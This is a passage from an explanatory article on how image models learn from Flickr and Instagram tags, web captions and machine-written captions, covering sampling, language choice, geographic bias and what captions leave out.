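Allowing for omitted tags helped a little, but calibration helped much more. Calibration used some of the students' labels to adjust one number per tag, which raised or lowered the classifier's scores for that tag on every photo. Izadinia and colleagues found that a small set of labels was enough, and estimated that this could cut the cost of annotation by a factor of 200. But the model trained on students' labels was still better at finding photos that match a single tag, scoring 81 against the robust model's 71.9. All of these models also used image features from a network trained on ImageNet, so even the uncalibrated ones depended on paid labelling.

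Robust regression can't correct the ranking in the park example. If π is 0.6, dividing the three tagging rates by it gives dog probabilities of 100, 10 and about 8 percent, so the empty park still ranks above the sofa. The method assumes that users are equally likely to omit a tag from every picture the tag fits, which Izadinia and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Misra and colleagues' method drops this assumption, but it's still impossible to tell from the tags alone how many sofa photos show dogs.

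### Flickr's own tagger

Boakye and colleagues, most of them at Yahoo, built a tagger for Flickr's photo search that could apply 4,562 tags. For each tag, they ranked photos by how well their titles, descriptions and tags together matched it, then trained on up to 4,000 of the best matches, without explicitly modeling label noise. This probably removes many irrelevant tags, since a photo with "dog" in both its title and its tags is a more reliable example than one with "dog" in a long list of tags. It doesn't help with photos of dogs whose text never mentions a dog.

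On 67 of COCO's object categories, the tagger trained only on Flickr users' text scored a mean average precision of 45.9 out of 100, almost the same as one that had started from ImageNet (46.1). Further training on COCO's own hand-made labels raised the score to 63.7, compared with 63.4 for a model that started from ImageNet and got the same further training. User-written text could therefore replace ImageNet as a starting point, but the hand-made labels still added almost 18 points. Some of that gain may come from learning COCO's kind of photo and its definitions of objects.

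People also had to set the tagger's probabilities. A product team may want to show only tags that are at least 90 percent certain, but so many labels are missing that the tags can't be used to measure how often a prediction is right. Boakye and colleagues ran the tagger on 100,000 random photos, looked at those with a score of around 0.9 for a given tag, and adjusted the scores until about nine in ten were correct. They called the process cumbersome and error-prone but critical.

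### Hashtag training at its largest

Meta, Facebook's parent company, returned to hashtags in 2022. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained the SWAG models on 3.6 billion Instagram images with about 27,000 hashtags. They merged synonymous hashtags and showed the models images with rare hashtags more often. The training targets were the same as in 2018.

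The best SWAG model reached 88.6 percent on ImageNet after fine-tuning, about 3 points more than the 2018 record. A network of the same design trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million labelled images, also scored 88.6 percent. The training procedures differed, but the comparison suggests that Meta needed roughly twelve images with hashtags for each of Google's labelled images to reach the same accuracy.

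Singh and colleagues matched SWAG's hashtags to ImageNet's categories through WordNet, so the model could also classify ImageNet's pictures without any training on them. It scored 65.1 percent. A correction that used all the test images, without their labels, and the knowledge that every category was equally common raised the score to 75.3 percent, close to the 76.2 percent of the best CLIP model.

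Singh and colleagues released the models without the layer that predicts hashtags, partly because its predictions contained troubling associations. Other developers could still build their own classifiers on what the models had learned.

In the same paper, Singh and colleagues examined whether the hashtags were needed by comparing SWAG with SEER, a self-supervised model trained on one billion Instagram images. Self-supervised models learn from images alone, for example by recognising that two crops come from the same picture. When both models used the same network design and only 1 percent of ImageNet's labels for fine-tuning, SWAG scored 79.2 percent and SEER 57.5. With all the labels, the scores were 87.9 and 83.8. SWAG was trained on more images, so hashtags may not explain the whole difference. Singh and colleagues warned that larger self-supervised models might change the result.

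### Knowing what without knowing where

In 2018, Mahajan and colleagues concluded that training on hashtags may make a model better at naming objects but worse at locating them. On keypoint detection, which means locating points such as a person's elbows and knees, a model pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.0 and one pretrained on a billion Instagram images scored 65.3. Instagram pretraining did help the larger models draw boxes around objects, but the gain was much bigger when a roughly placed box counted as correct than when more precise boxes scored higher.

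Hashtags and ImageNet labels both apply to the whole picture, so a model can predict "dog" from either without working out where the dog is. This alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between training on hashtags and training on ImageNet. ImageNet photos more often show a single object in the centre, which may make it easier to connect the label with the right part of the image, but the 2018 experiments did not test this.

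Models trained on captions have a similar problem. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the middle layers of their model contained detailed information about where things are, but the final output did not. Further training brought much of it to the output. This suggests that learning from text doesn't have to destroy spatial information, although developers may need an extra step to use it.

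### From hashtags to captions, and to images alone

CLIP's method of matching images with captions has largely replaced hashtag prediction as the way image models learn from text. Meta used this method to train Perception Encoder, released in April 2025, on 5.4 billion public pairs of images and alt text, then trained it briefly on 22 million videos with captions written by a model. It classifies ImageNet's pictures with 85.4 percent accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels. The 2018 hashtag model needed fine-tuning on those labels to reach the same accuracy.

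Meta still trains models on hashtags. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from public Facebook and Instagram posts in three stages. It learns first to fill in hidden parts of images and videos, then to predict hashtags on about 5 billion images and 5 billion videos, and finally to match images and videos with text. For videos, the researchers preferred hashtags to users' captions, which they found were often generic or noisy. The model scores 88.1 percent on ImageNet, and a version trained only on images scores 89.3 percent. Both scores reflect the whole training procedure, so they don't show how much the hashtags contributed.

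DINOv3 learns from Instagram images without the accompanying text. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public posts. They used an earlier model, DINOv2, to group similar images, then drew a balanced selection of 1.689 billion. They added images resembling those in chosen datasets, and some standard research collections, including ImageNet. DINOv3 then learned by producing matching representations for different crops of the same image and by predicting the features of hidden patches.

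The table compares it with the main version of Perception Encoder, which learned from text. Siméoni and colleagues kept both models fixed in these tests.

| Test | Perception Encoder | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object (ImageNet, linear classifier) | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Labelling each part of a scene (ADE20k) | 38.9 | 55.9 |
| Matching points on different objects of the same kind (SPair) | 23.1 | 58.7 |

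DINOv3 is less than a point behind Perception Encoder at naming objects and far ahead at locating them, so Singh and colleagues were right to expect that scale might change their result. DINOv3 is also more than three times as large, but size can't explain the gap on the matching test, because the much smaller DINOv2 scored 56.1. Training without text isn't enough to produce a high score either, since Web-DINO, another self-supervised model about as large as DINOv3, scored only 32.2. A version of Perception Encoder with extra training for spatial tasks scored 49.6.

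The choice of training images matters a great deal when there are no labels. In shorter training runs, a model trained on the unselected Instagram images scored 70.1 percent on one test of identifying plant and animal species, while a model trained on the full mixture of data scored 87.0 percent. Some of that improvement may reflect preparation for the tests. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises DINOv2 and DINOv3 for using benchmark images to find similar training images, and warns that such models may be fragile on different kinds of data.

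A model trained on images without text doesn't learn which words describe what it recognises. To let people search with text, Siméoni and colleagues later trained a text encoder to match captions to DINOv3's output, so the words still come from captions.

Users also influence such a model through the pictures they post. *Position* (Lao, 2026) argues that a model trained without labels still learns from human choices, because a photographer decides what to put in the centre of the frame and a dataset's creator decides which images to keep. In the invented example, the missing "dog" tags on sofa photos would not mislead DINOv3. But if people rarely posted pictures of dogs on sofas, it would have few to learn from.

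## Uneven vocabulary, languages and places

Users post and name a few things very often and most things rarely. A training set built from their photos and words may contain millions of sunsets but only a few examples of some kitchen tools. It also covers some countries much more than others. Developers can reduce part of this imbalance by choosing which words count as labels and how often to show the model each image, but they can't add photos that nobody posted.

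### Common and rare words

Tags follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few words are common and most are rare. In the textbook version, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears half as often as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as often.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 different tags, with one tag per photo, and the most common tag is on a million photos. The rarest tag is then on 1,000 photos, and the whole collection has about 7.5 million. The ten most common tags cover 39 percent of the photos, while the 500 rarest cover 9 percent. If a model trains on random batches of 8,000 photos, an average batch contains about 1,070 examples of the most common tag and one example of the rarest.

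Among the 17,000 Instagram hashtags that Mahajan and colleagues used in 2018, the most common, #fineart, appeared more than a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront. Under the textbook version of Zipf's law, the ratio would be only 17,000. If a model is trained on hashtags in their natural proportions, a slight improvement on #fineart lowers its training error far more than learning to recognize a shirtfront.

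### Which hashtags count as labels

To choose hashtags for training the SWAG models, Singh and colleagues began with every hashtag that users in the United States had written more than once in public posts. A short program looked each one up in WordNet. It ignored hashtags of fewer than three letters and tried splitting each hashtag in two, so that #polarbear could match "polar bear". It kept a hashtag only if at least one of its meanings was an animal, an artefact, a food, a plant, an event or a natural object. Hashtags with exactly the same set of meanings, such as #eggplant and #aubergine, became one label. About 75,000 raw hashtags gave about 27,000 labels.

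The accepted meanings don't include place names, so #newyork was excluded. The rule therefore removes many tags that are true but hard to learn from, such as the "Milan" on most of Marshall's mosaic photos. It kept ambiguous hashtags. #crane remained a single label for the bird and the machine, and #rip qualified because it can mean a tear in a shirt, although Instagram users commonly write it for "rest in peace".

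Singh and colleagues collected images from users around the world, except in some countries they excluded for legal reasons, but they took the vocabulary from American users and an English dictionary. A photo from Madrid tagged only #perro, Spanish for "dog", would not have entered the collection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their models work less well in countries where people don't speak English, which they attribute to the English hashtags.

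The choice of vocabulary can matter more than the number of images. Mahajan and colleagues' network scored 83.6 percent with a linear classifier after training on 3.5 billion images with the general vocabulary of 17,000 hashtags. It scored 83.3 percent after training on only 940 million images with hashtags that matched ImageNet's categories. In their comparisons, networks trained with the matched vocabulary did better than networks trained on twice as many images without it.

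This advantage depends on the test. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories, the general vocabulary scored about 7 points higher. On bird species, the matched vocabulary was better only up to about 100 million images. A developer who knows what a model is for can gain a lot by choosing suitable hashtags, but part of the benchmark score then reflects that choice, as it does in Mahajan and colleagues' 2018 record.

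### Showing rare hashtags more often

With the vocabulary settled, Mahajan and colleagues compared three ways of drawing images for training. Natural sampling keeps the proportions found on Instagram. Uniform sampling picks a hashtag at random, with equal chances for all, and then picks an image that has it. Square-root sampling is a compromise between the two. In practice, they put several copies of images with rare hashtags into the training list. For a hashtag h that appears on f(h) images, the number of copies is

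r(h) = max(1, t / f(h)) for uniform sampling

r(h) = max(1, √(t / f(h))) for square-root sampling

where t is a threshold that sets the length of the list. A photo with several hashtags gets as many copies as its rarest hashtag requires, and the software deletes the more common hashtags from the surplus copies. Otherwise, every extra #shirtfront might bring an extra #fineart with it.

The table applies this to the most common and the rarest tag in the invented collection, with t set to one million.

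| Sampling | Times the model sees the common tag | Times it sees the rare tag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Square-root | 1,000,000 | about 31,600 | 32 to 1 |
| Uniform | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |

Uniform and square-root sampling both raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points over natural sampling, whether the test had 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 ImageNet categories. Replacing a quarter of the hashtags at random lowered a larger network's accuracy by only about 2 points, so the proportions of the hashtags mattered more here than a good deal of label noise. However, the test favours resampling, because ImageNet's test set has 50 images in every category and so gives rare things the same weight as common ones, unlike the photos people take.

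For SWAG, Singh and colleagues used square-root sampling and also increased about 100-fold the sampling rate of images with a rare hashtag, one found on fewer than 5,000 images, so that these images made up 30 percent of the training examples. In a trial with 100 million images, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.9 to 76.6 percent. Accuracy fell to 76.3 percent when these images made up half the training examples, and to 75.5 percent when they made up 70 percent. Copies of the same few photos add no new examples of a shirtfront, and they take the place of more varied images.

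### Balancing captions by concept

Captions have no fixed list of labels, so a developer who wants to balance them has to decide what to count. OpenAI capped the number of CLIP's training pairs for each search phrase, but it published few details. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the method in *Demystifying CLIP Data* and called their version MetaCLIP. Their list of search phrases has about 500,000 entries: the concepts in WordNet, words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often appear together, and the titles of widely read Wikipedia articles.

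They applied the list to English alt text from Common Crawl and kept each image-text pair whose text contained at least one entry. This removed about half of the pairs, including many whose text was only a date or an identification number, and left 1.6 billion pairs with an average of 3.5 matches each. About 16,000 entries, or 3.2 percent of the list, accounted for 94.5 percent of all matches, while 114,000 entries had none. Many of the most common entries were words like "of" and "the", but "photo" had 54 million matches.

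The software then draws a sample. An entry e with n(e) matches selects each of its pairs with a probability of t/n(e), or 1 if it has fewer than t matches, and t is OpenAI's cap of 20,000. A pair stays if any of its entries selects it, so its chance of staying is

1 − Π (1 − min(1, t / n(e)))

where the product runs over all the entries in its text. Suppose "dog" has 2 million matches. It then selects a given caption with a probability of 1 percent, and "photo" does so with a probability of about 0.04 percent. "Photo of a dog" has a total chance of about 1.1 percent. If the caption names a breed with fewer than 20,000 matches, the pair is certain to stay. Captions with several specific words therefore do well, and "untitled photo" does badly.

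Xu and colleagues trained the same small CLIP model on different selections, always for 12.8 billion pairs in total, counting repeats.

| Training data | Different pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random web pairs in any language | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Random English pairs | 400 million | 57.4% |
| English pairs that match the list | 400 million | 60.8% |
| All English pairs that match the list | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
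| Balanced selection from those pairs | 400 million | 65.5% |

The balanced selection did better than both the whole pool it came from, which was four times as large, and OpenAI's 400 million pairs, which gave 63.4 percent accuracy. With balancing, accuracy on bird species rose from 50.8 to 63.4 percent, but accuracy on car models fell from 77.0 to 70.7, probably because the web has so many captions about cars that the cap removed useful examples.

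Balancing also helped on CC3M, a much smaller collection. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) compared models trained on half of CC3M's pairs. The ordinary CLIP model scored 11.5 percent on ImageNet, the model trained on MetaCLIP's selection scored 12.9, and one trained with a simpler selection method, based on the frequency of caption words, scored 13.4. The exact list of concepts may therefore matter less than cutting back the most common words.

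All these methods use only the text. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that this would be enough if captions matched their images perfectly. Since they don't, a selection with balanced captions can still contain too many images of the same thing. For example, a thousand photos of dogs on sofas aren't counted as dog photos if their captions say things like "lazy Sunday". The paper proposes balancing the images as well, by grouping similar ones and sampling from each group.

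### How closely accuracy follows frequency

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, directly tested the link between frequency and accuracy. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of image classification, image search and image generation, and counted how often each appeared in five training collections, including LAION-400M and the 15 million captioned photos from YFCC100M. An image counted only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

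Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 10 points, the next 10 points take another 9,000 examples, and the 10 after that take another 90,000. The pattern held across the collections and for both kinds of model. For the image generators, though, the main measure was how attractive the pictures looked, which is weaker evidence that a model has learned what a word means.

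Models might do well on common concepts only because large collections contain near copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million LAION images and removed the 50 million that most resembled the test images. Accuracy fell, but its relationship with concept frequency remained. The relationship also held in an experiment with entirely synthetic images and captions.

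Rare concepts may also be inherently harder. People write the name of a particular aircraft variant less often than "plane", and the variants are harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues' experiment helps separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty, because balancing changed how often concepts appeared while the tests stayed the same. The gain on birds and the loss on cars suggest that frequency itself matters.

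Udandarao and colleagues also found that the collections had very similar patterns of common and rare concepts, even though their makers had selected the data in very different ways. Combining web collections is therefore an inefficient way to get more examples of rare concepts.

### Who uploads, and from where

Some things are rare in training data because they are rare everywhere, and others because the people who see them every day upload few photos. The photos and videos in YFCC100M come from 249 countries and territories, but 46.2 percent of the videos are from the United States. The share was 42.7 percent in a random sample of public Flickr items, so most of this skew comes from Flickr itself. Only six cities have photos or videos from more than 10,000 users: Hong Kong, London, New York, Paris, San Francisco and Tokyo.

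Most of the collection's 25 most common camera models are digital SLRs, the larger cameras that professionals and keen amateurs use, whereas iPhones were the most popular cameras on Flickr as a whole. The collection's makers suggest that Creative Commons licences attract a particular group of photographers. Individual users can also have a large influence. One photographer contributed about 200,000 pictures of street life, more than a thousand times the average user's total.

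### Recognition by country and income

Researchers can test how models handle less familiar homes with Dollar Street, a collection of about 38,000 photos of household items in 63 countries. It records each household's income, which can greatly affect what a stove or a toothbrush looks like. Singh and colleagues found that SWAG's hashtag model identified 48 percent of the items correctly and was more accurate in the United States and Europe than in most other countries.

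Singh and colleagues suspected that Dollar Street might have problems of its own, so they repeated the test on a private collection of millions of images from 15 countries. Overall accuracy differed by only about 5 points between countries, but the differences were larger for particular categories. For some pairs of countries, accuracy in one was less than 80 percent of that in the other for up to 35 percent of categories. By this measure the model did worst in Egypt and Nigeria, while overall accuracy was lowest in Brazil and Japan.

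### What English-only selection costs

Developers add to the skew when they discard captions that aren't in English, as they did for CLIP and the first MetaCLIP. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 44 percent of the alt texts collected from the web were in English, so an English-only rule would discard more than half. Xu and colleagues got a better ImageNet score with the English pairs than with the mixture of languages, which shows why developers still use such a rule.

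In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured what is lost by training only on English captions. They trained models of the same design on 10 billion pairs each from WebLI, Google's private collection of web images and text. One version learned only from English captions, another from captions in all languages, and a third from those same captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

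| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

The translated captions gave significantly better results than the English ones on all three of the more international tests, though a developer who looked only at ImageNet would choose the English captions. The English-only model mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. Leaving the captions untranslated gave smaller gains, and the 0.3-point gain on Dollar Street is within the variation between training runs.

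English-only selection also hurt recognition most for items from poorer homes. The English-only model identified 29.9 percent of the items from households in the lowest income group and 62.4 percent from those in the highest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide captions, the gap was 27.4 points, so the choice of language explains about 5 points and other causes explain the rest.

Pouget and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by training models on worldwide data first and then briefly on English captions. These models matched or beat the English-only models on ImageNet and COCO, and still did better on the international tests. Models that started with English captions remained behind on the international tests even after further training on worldwide data.

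### Balancing captions in 300 languages

Chuang and colleagues looked for a method that needed neither translation nor a separate English stage. They made word lists from Wikipedia in 329 languages and from WordNet in 31. Software identifies the language of each alt text and searches the text only for entries on that language's list, because the same string of letters can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" means "with" in German, but in English it usually refers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

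A single cap doesn't suit every language. Xu and colleagues used a cap of 170,000 matches per entry for their largest English collection, but in a language with little text on the web, hardly any word appears that often, so the same cap would barely limit common words. Chuang and colleagues instead kept constant the share of matches that come from entries below the cap, which is about 6 percent in English. For every other language, the software ranks the entries from rarest to most common, adds up their matches until it reaches the same percentage, and uses the last entry's match count as the cap. The resulting collection has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English, according to slides for *MetaCLIP 2*.

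Earlier multilingual models performed worse in English than comparable English-only ones. In a small model, the new method reduced this loss but did not remove it. ImageNet accuracy was 67.5 percent with English data alone, 61.1 percent with all languages under a single cap, and 64.7 percent with a separate cap for each language. The table shows results for a much larger model. The landmark and household scores are not comparable with those of Pouget and colleagues, who used different models and training data.

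| Training data | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet | Landmarks | Household items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| All except English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 68.6% | 35.7% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% |

The model trained longer and on all languages was slightly better on ImageNet than the English-only model. Chuang and colleagues chose 29 billion pairs so that it would see as many English captions as the English-only model had. But the English-only model didn't get the extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the other languages. The gain on landmarks is much clearer, since accuracy rose by 13 points without extra training.

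By contrast, about 90 percent of the training data for Google's SigLIP 2, also from 2025, is in English. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, it scored 83.2 percent on ImageNet, about 2 points more than their best model, but only 48.5 percent on landmarks. It scored 40.8 percent on a version of ImageNet with category names in 280 languages, where their model scored 50.2. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the language mix may not explain all of the gaps in their scores.

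Adding captions in more languages barely improved accuracy on household items. Accuracy was the same as with English captions after equal training, and only 0.7 points higher after more than twice as much training. A likely reason is that few people in any language post captioned photos of their stoves, and poorer households are less likely to be online at all. Dropping the English-only rule probably adds many new examples of landmarks, because people who live near a landmark post pictures of it and write its name, often in their own language.

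## What captions leave out, and what machine-written captions restore

Captions in more languages bring in new places and things, but they can't supply information that people everywhere leave out. Few people write how many chairs are in a photo, which side the lamp is on or what is missing from the room. This reporting bias affects some kinds of information much more than others. Many developers now have a model write new captions instead. These cover much more of the picture, but they introduce new errors and often omit the names and places that the uploader knew.

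### Why people don't write what is obvious

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains these omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice argued that people cooperate when they talk by following a few unspoken rules, or maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Quality is to say only what you have good reason to believe, relevance is to keep to the point, and manner is to be clear.

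Someone at a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". The second caption would be better for training a model to count, but friends who read the post don't care about the number and can see the field for themselves.

Captions leave out other information for similar reasons. Most people would write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the longer version suggests that the order matters and doesn't make clear whether "left" is from the viewer's side or the dog's. Under a photo of a boy throwing a ball, people don't add that the ball will come down, because it is too obvious. They also don't mention that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots, unless the reader had some reason to expect one.

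### How rare the missing information is

Kamath and colleagues estimated how often captions express spatial relations, counts, negation and time. They searched several collections for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" (space), the numbers from two to ten (counts), "not" and "n't" (negation), and "before" and "after" (time). Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so for each collection and each kind of information they read 100 matching captions and reduced the estimate by the share of false matches.

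The table shows the estimated percentage of texts that actually express each kind of information. LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together and answer questions about pictures.

| Text | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
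| LLaVA-1.5 training text | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training text | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

These figures are rough. In LAION-2B, 8.8 percent of captions contained a number word or numeral, and in about a fifth of a sample of 100 of those, the number was a count of something in the picture. With a sample that small, the true share of all captions that include a count could be anywhere from about 1 to 2.4 percent. The keyword lists also leave out "behind", "next to" and "without", so the table covers only some of the ways to express a spatial relation or a negation.

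Even 0.1 percent of LAION-2B is more than two million captions, but "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of the dataset's captions. "Black" is also easier to learn than "before", because black shoes and a black horse are visibly the same colour. Scenes from before a game and before an exam look nothing alike, so a model can't easily apply what it learned from one to the other.

### Testing models on what captions omit

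Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests to find out whether models had learned these things anyway. In each test, the model receives one picture and must choose the right description or, in some cases, give a number.

The spatial test has 412 photos, each showing two household objects, with one on, under, left of or right of the other. The counting test has 507 pictures, each showing two to ten of the same thing. The time test has 200 questions on whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. The negation test has 800 pictures, and every option has the form "a photo of a door that is not red". Three of the four options are wrong because they deny something true of the object. If the door is red, wooden and closed, the right answer might be "not blue".

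| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Small CLIP model | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| Small CLIP model, with translated captions | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
| Large CLIP model | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo (7B-D) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
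| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

People scored an estimated 100 percent on all four tests. The CLIP models come from OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION. These models scored below chance on the negation test because the word "not" made almost no difference to their choice. They picked "not red" for the red door because "red" matched the picture. GPT-4o also scored below chance on the negation test.

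CLIP's best results are in counting, the most common of the four kinds of information in LAION. This fits the reporting-bias explanation, although the pictures in the counting test originally came from LAION, so the CLIP models may have seen them in training. The results of the two question-answering models fit it less well. LLaVA-1.5's training text expresses spatial relations about twice as often as Molmo's, yet Molmo scored 26 points higher on the spatial test. This may be partly because Molmo also learned from coordinates that mark where objects are, which the keyword search didn't count.

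### More data, bigger models and other languages

Larger training runs didn't close the gap. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs and shown between 3 and 34 billion examples. Errors on ImageNet fall steeply as models and datasets grow, but errors on the spatial and time tests didn't fall at all. Negation improved very slightly, with an error rate still around 87 percent. Counting improved more, but reaching human accuracy at that rate would take several orders of magnitude more computing. The researchers acknowledge that such trends can break at much larger scales.

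Kamath and colleagues also tested a small CLIP model whose training data included foreign captions translated into English. It did worse than the comparable English-only model on three of the tests and slightly better on negation, though still below chance. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. That is plausible, but they didn't count how often the translated captions contain it. The English-only model also had the advantage of training on LAION, which may have contributed to the large gap in counting.

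Results for negation are similar in other languages. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models in seven languages. Even the multilingual CLIP model with the most equal results across languages averaged only 41 percent.

Not everyone agrees that the shortage of examples is the main problem. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that models fail at negation largely because of how they compare images with text, and notes that earlier attempts to add captions with negation to CLIP's training didn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues similarly explain that CLIP only has to tell a caption from the others in its batch, so the word "beach" is usually enough to match an image with "a beach with no people", and the model gains almost nothing from learning what "no people" means. A model that learns to write captions has to predict every word, which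 may be one reason LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo did better.

### What people write when asked

People can easily supply this information when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption 100 COCO images in at least eight words. Different groups received the instructions for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 or PixMo (part of Molmo's training data), or new instructions that asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of each 100 captions contained them.

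| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for the number and position of objects, and people mentioned both more often. But they wrote almost nothing about time until the new instructions asked for it. With only 100 captions for each set of instructions, small differences mean little, but the rise in negation from 2 to 52 percent is far too large to be chance.

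Asking for longer captions recovers only some of the missing information. When people had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, 10 of 50 captions expressed a spatial relation and 25 contained a count, about double the earlier rates, but none mentioned time or what was absent.

Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a full training set this way. Instead, they briefly trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 existing examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, to match the share their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. The same amount of extra training with only 6.9 percent counting examples raised it to 50.7 percent. The gap between the two results is about 19 of the 507 pictures, which is modest evidence that more counting examples help. The experiment also didn't test the new captions themselves.

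### Newer models on harder tasks

The commercial models in these tests date from 2024, and some had already nearly solved the simple spatial test. Newer models still had trouble with harder tests. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50 percent on a test of spatial imagery where people score about 79 percent.

*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on three kinds of computer-generated puzzle: identifying which faces of an unfolded cube will end up opposite each other, counting the cubes in a partly hidden tower, and counting the connected groups in a picture. GPT-5.5 scored 59, 33 and 28 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53, 19 and 7 percent. Thirty people who tried 60 of the puzzles averaged 81, 69 and 64 percent.

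These puzzles require several steps of reasoning as well as a correct view of the picture, so the low scores don't show that missing information in captions caused the errors. They also don't show how models released since then would perform.

### How a model writes a new caption

A synthetic caption is one that a model writes to replace or supplement the original text. OpenAI used such captions on a large scale to train its image generator DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues found that people's captions left out background objects (such as the sink in a kitchen), the number and position of things, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. Some alt text didn't describe the image at all. For example, one photo of a bathtub came with an advertisement for a plumbing website.

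A captioning model, or captioner, works like a language model that can also use a picture. It writes a caption one word or part of a word at a time. For an image i and a caption made up of the pieces t₁, t₂ and so on, training maximises

L = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | earlier pieces, F(i))

where F(i) is the list of numbers that CLIP's image encoder produces for the picture. The sum is high when the model gives a high probability to each piece that really comes next.

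Betker and colleagues first trained their captioner on ordinary web captions, so it learned to leave out the same details their writers had. They then trained it further on a small set of long captions that described the subject, the background, the style and any visible text, and ran it on every image in the training set. For the bathtub image, it wrote several sentences about the white finish, the three lamps, the window and a potted plant.

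This can supply the labels missing from the invented example of the dog on the sofa. If the owner wrote only "lazy Sunday", a captioning model will probably mention both the dog and the sofa.

Developers can discard the original text or keep some of it. For DALL-E 3, Betker and colleagues used a synthetic caption 95 percent of the time and the original 5 percent. They kept some originals because an image generator can learn subtle patterns in synthetic captions, such as always starting with "a", and may then work badly with prompts written differently.

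### What synthetic captions do for CLIP

In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) tried to save images that developers would normally discard because of poor captions. They started with 128 million image-text pairs from CommonPool and kept the original text for the 30 percent that matched best. They used the captioning model BLIP2 to generate new text for the rest, and kept the new pairs that matched well enough.

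CLIP models trained on the best mixtures of original and machine-written captions scored 2 points higher on ImageNet than models trained on the best selection of original captions, and 4 points higher on average across 38 tests. The gain was largest in retrieval (finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption), where the score rose from 19.7 with the best-matching original captions to 38.0 with the mixture.

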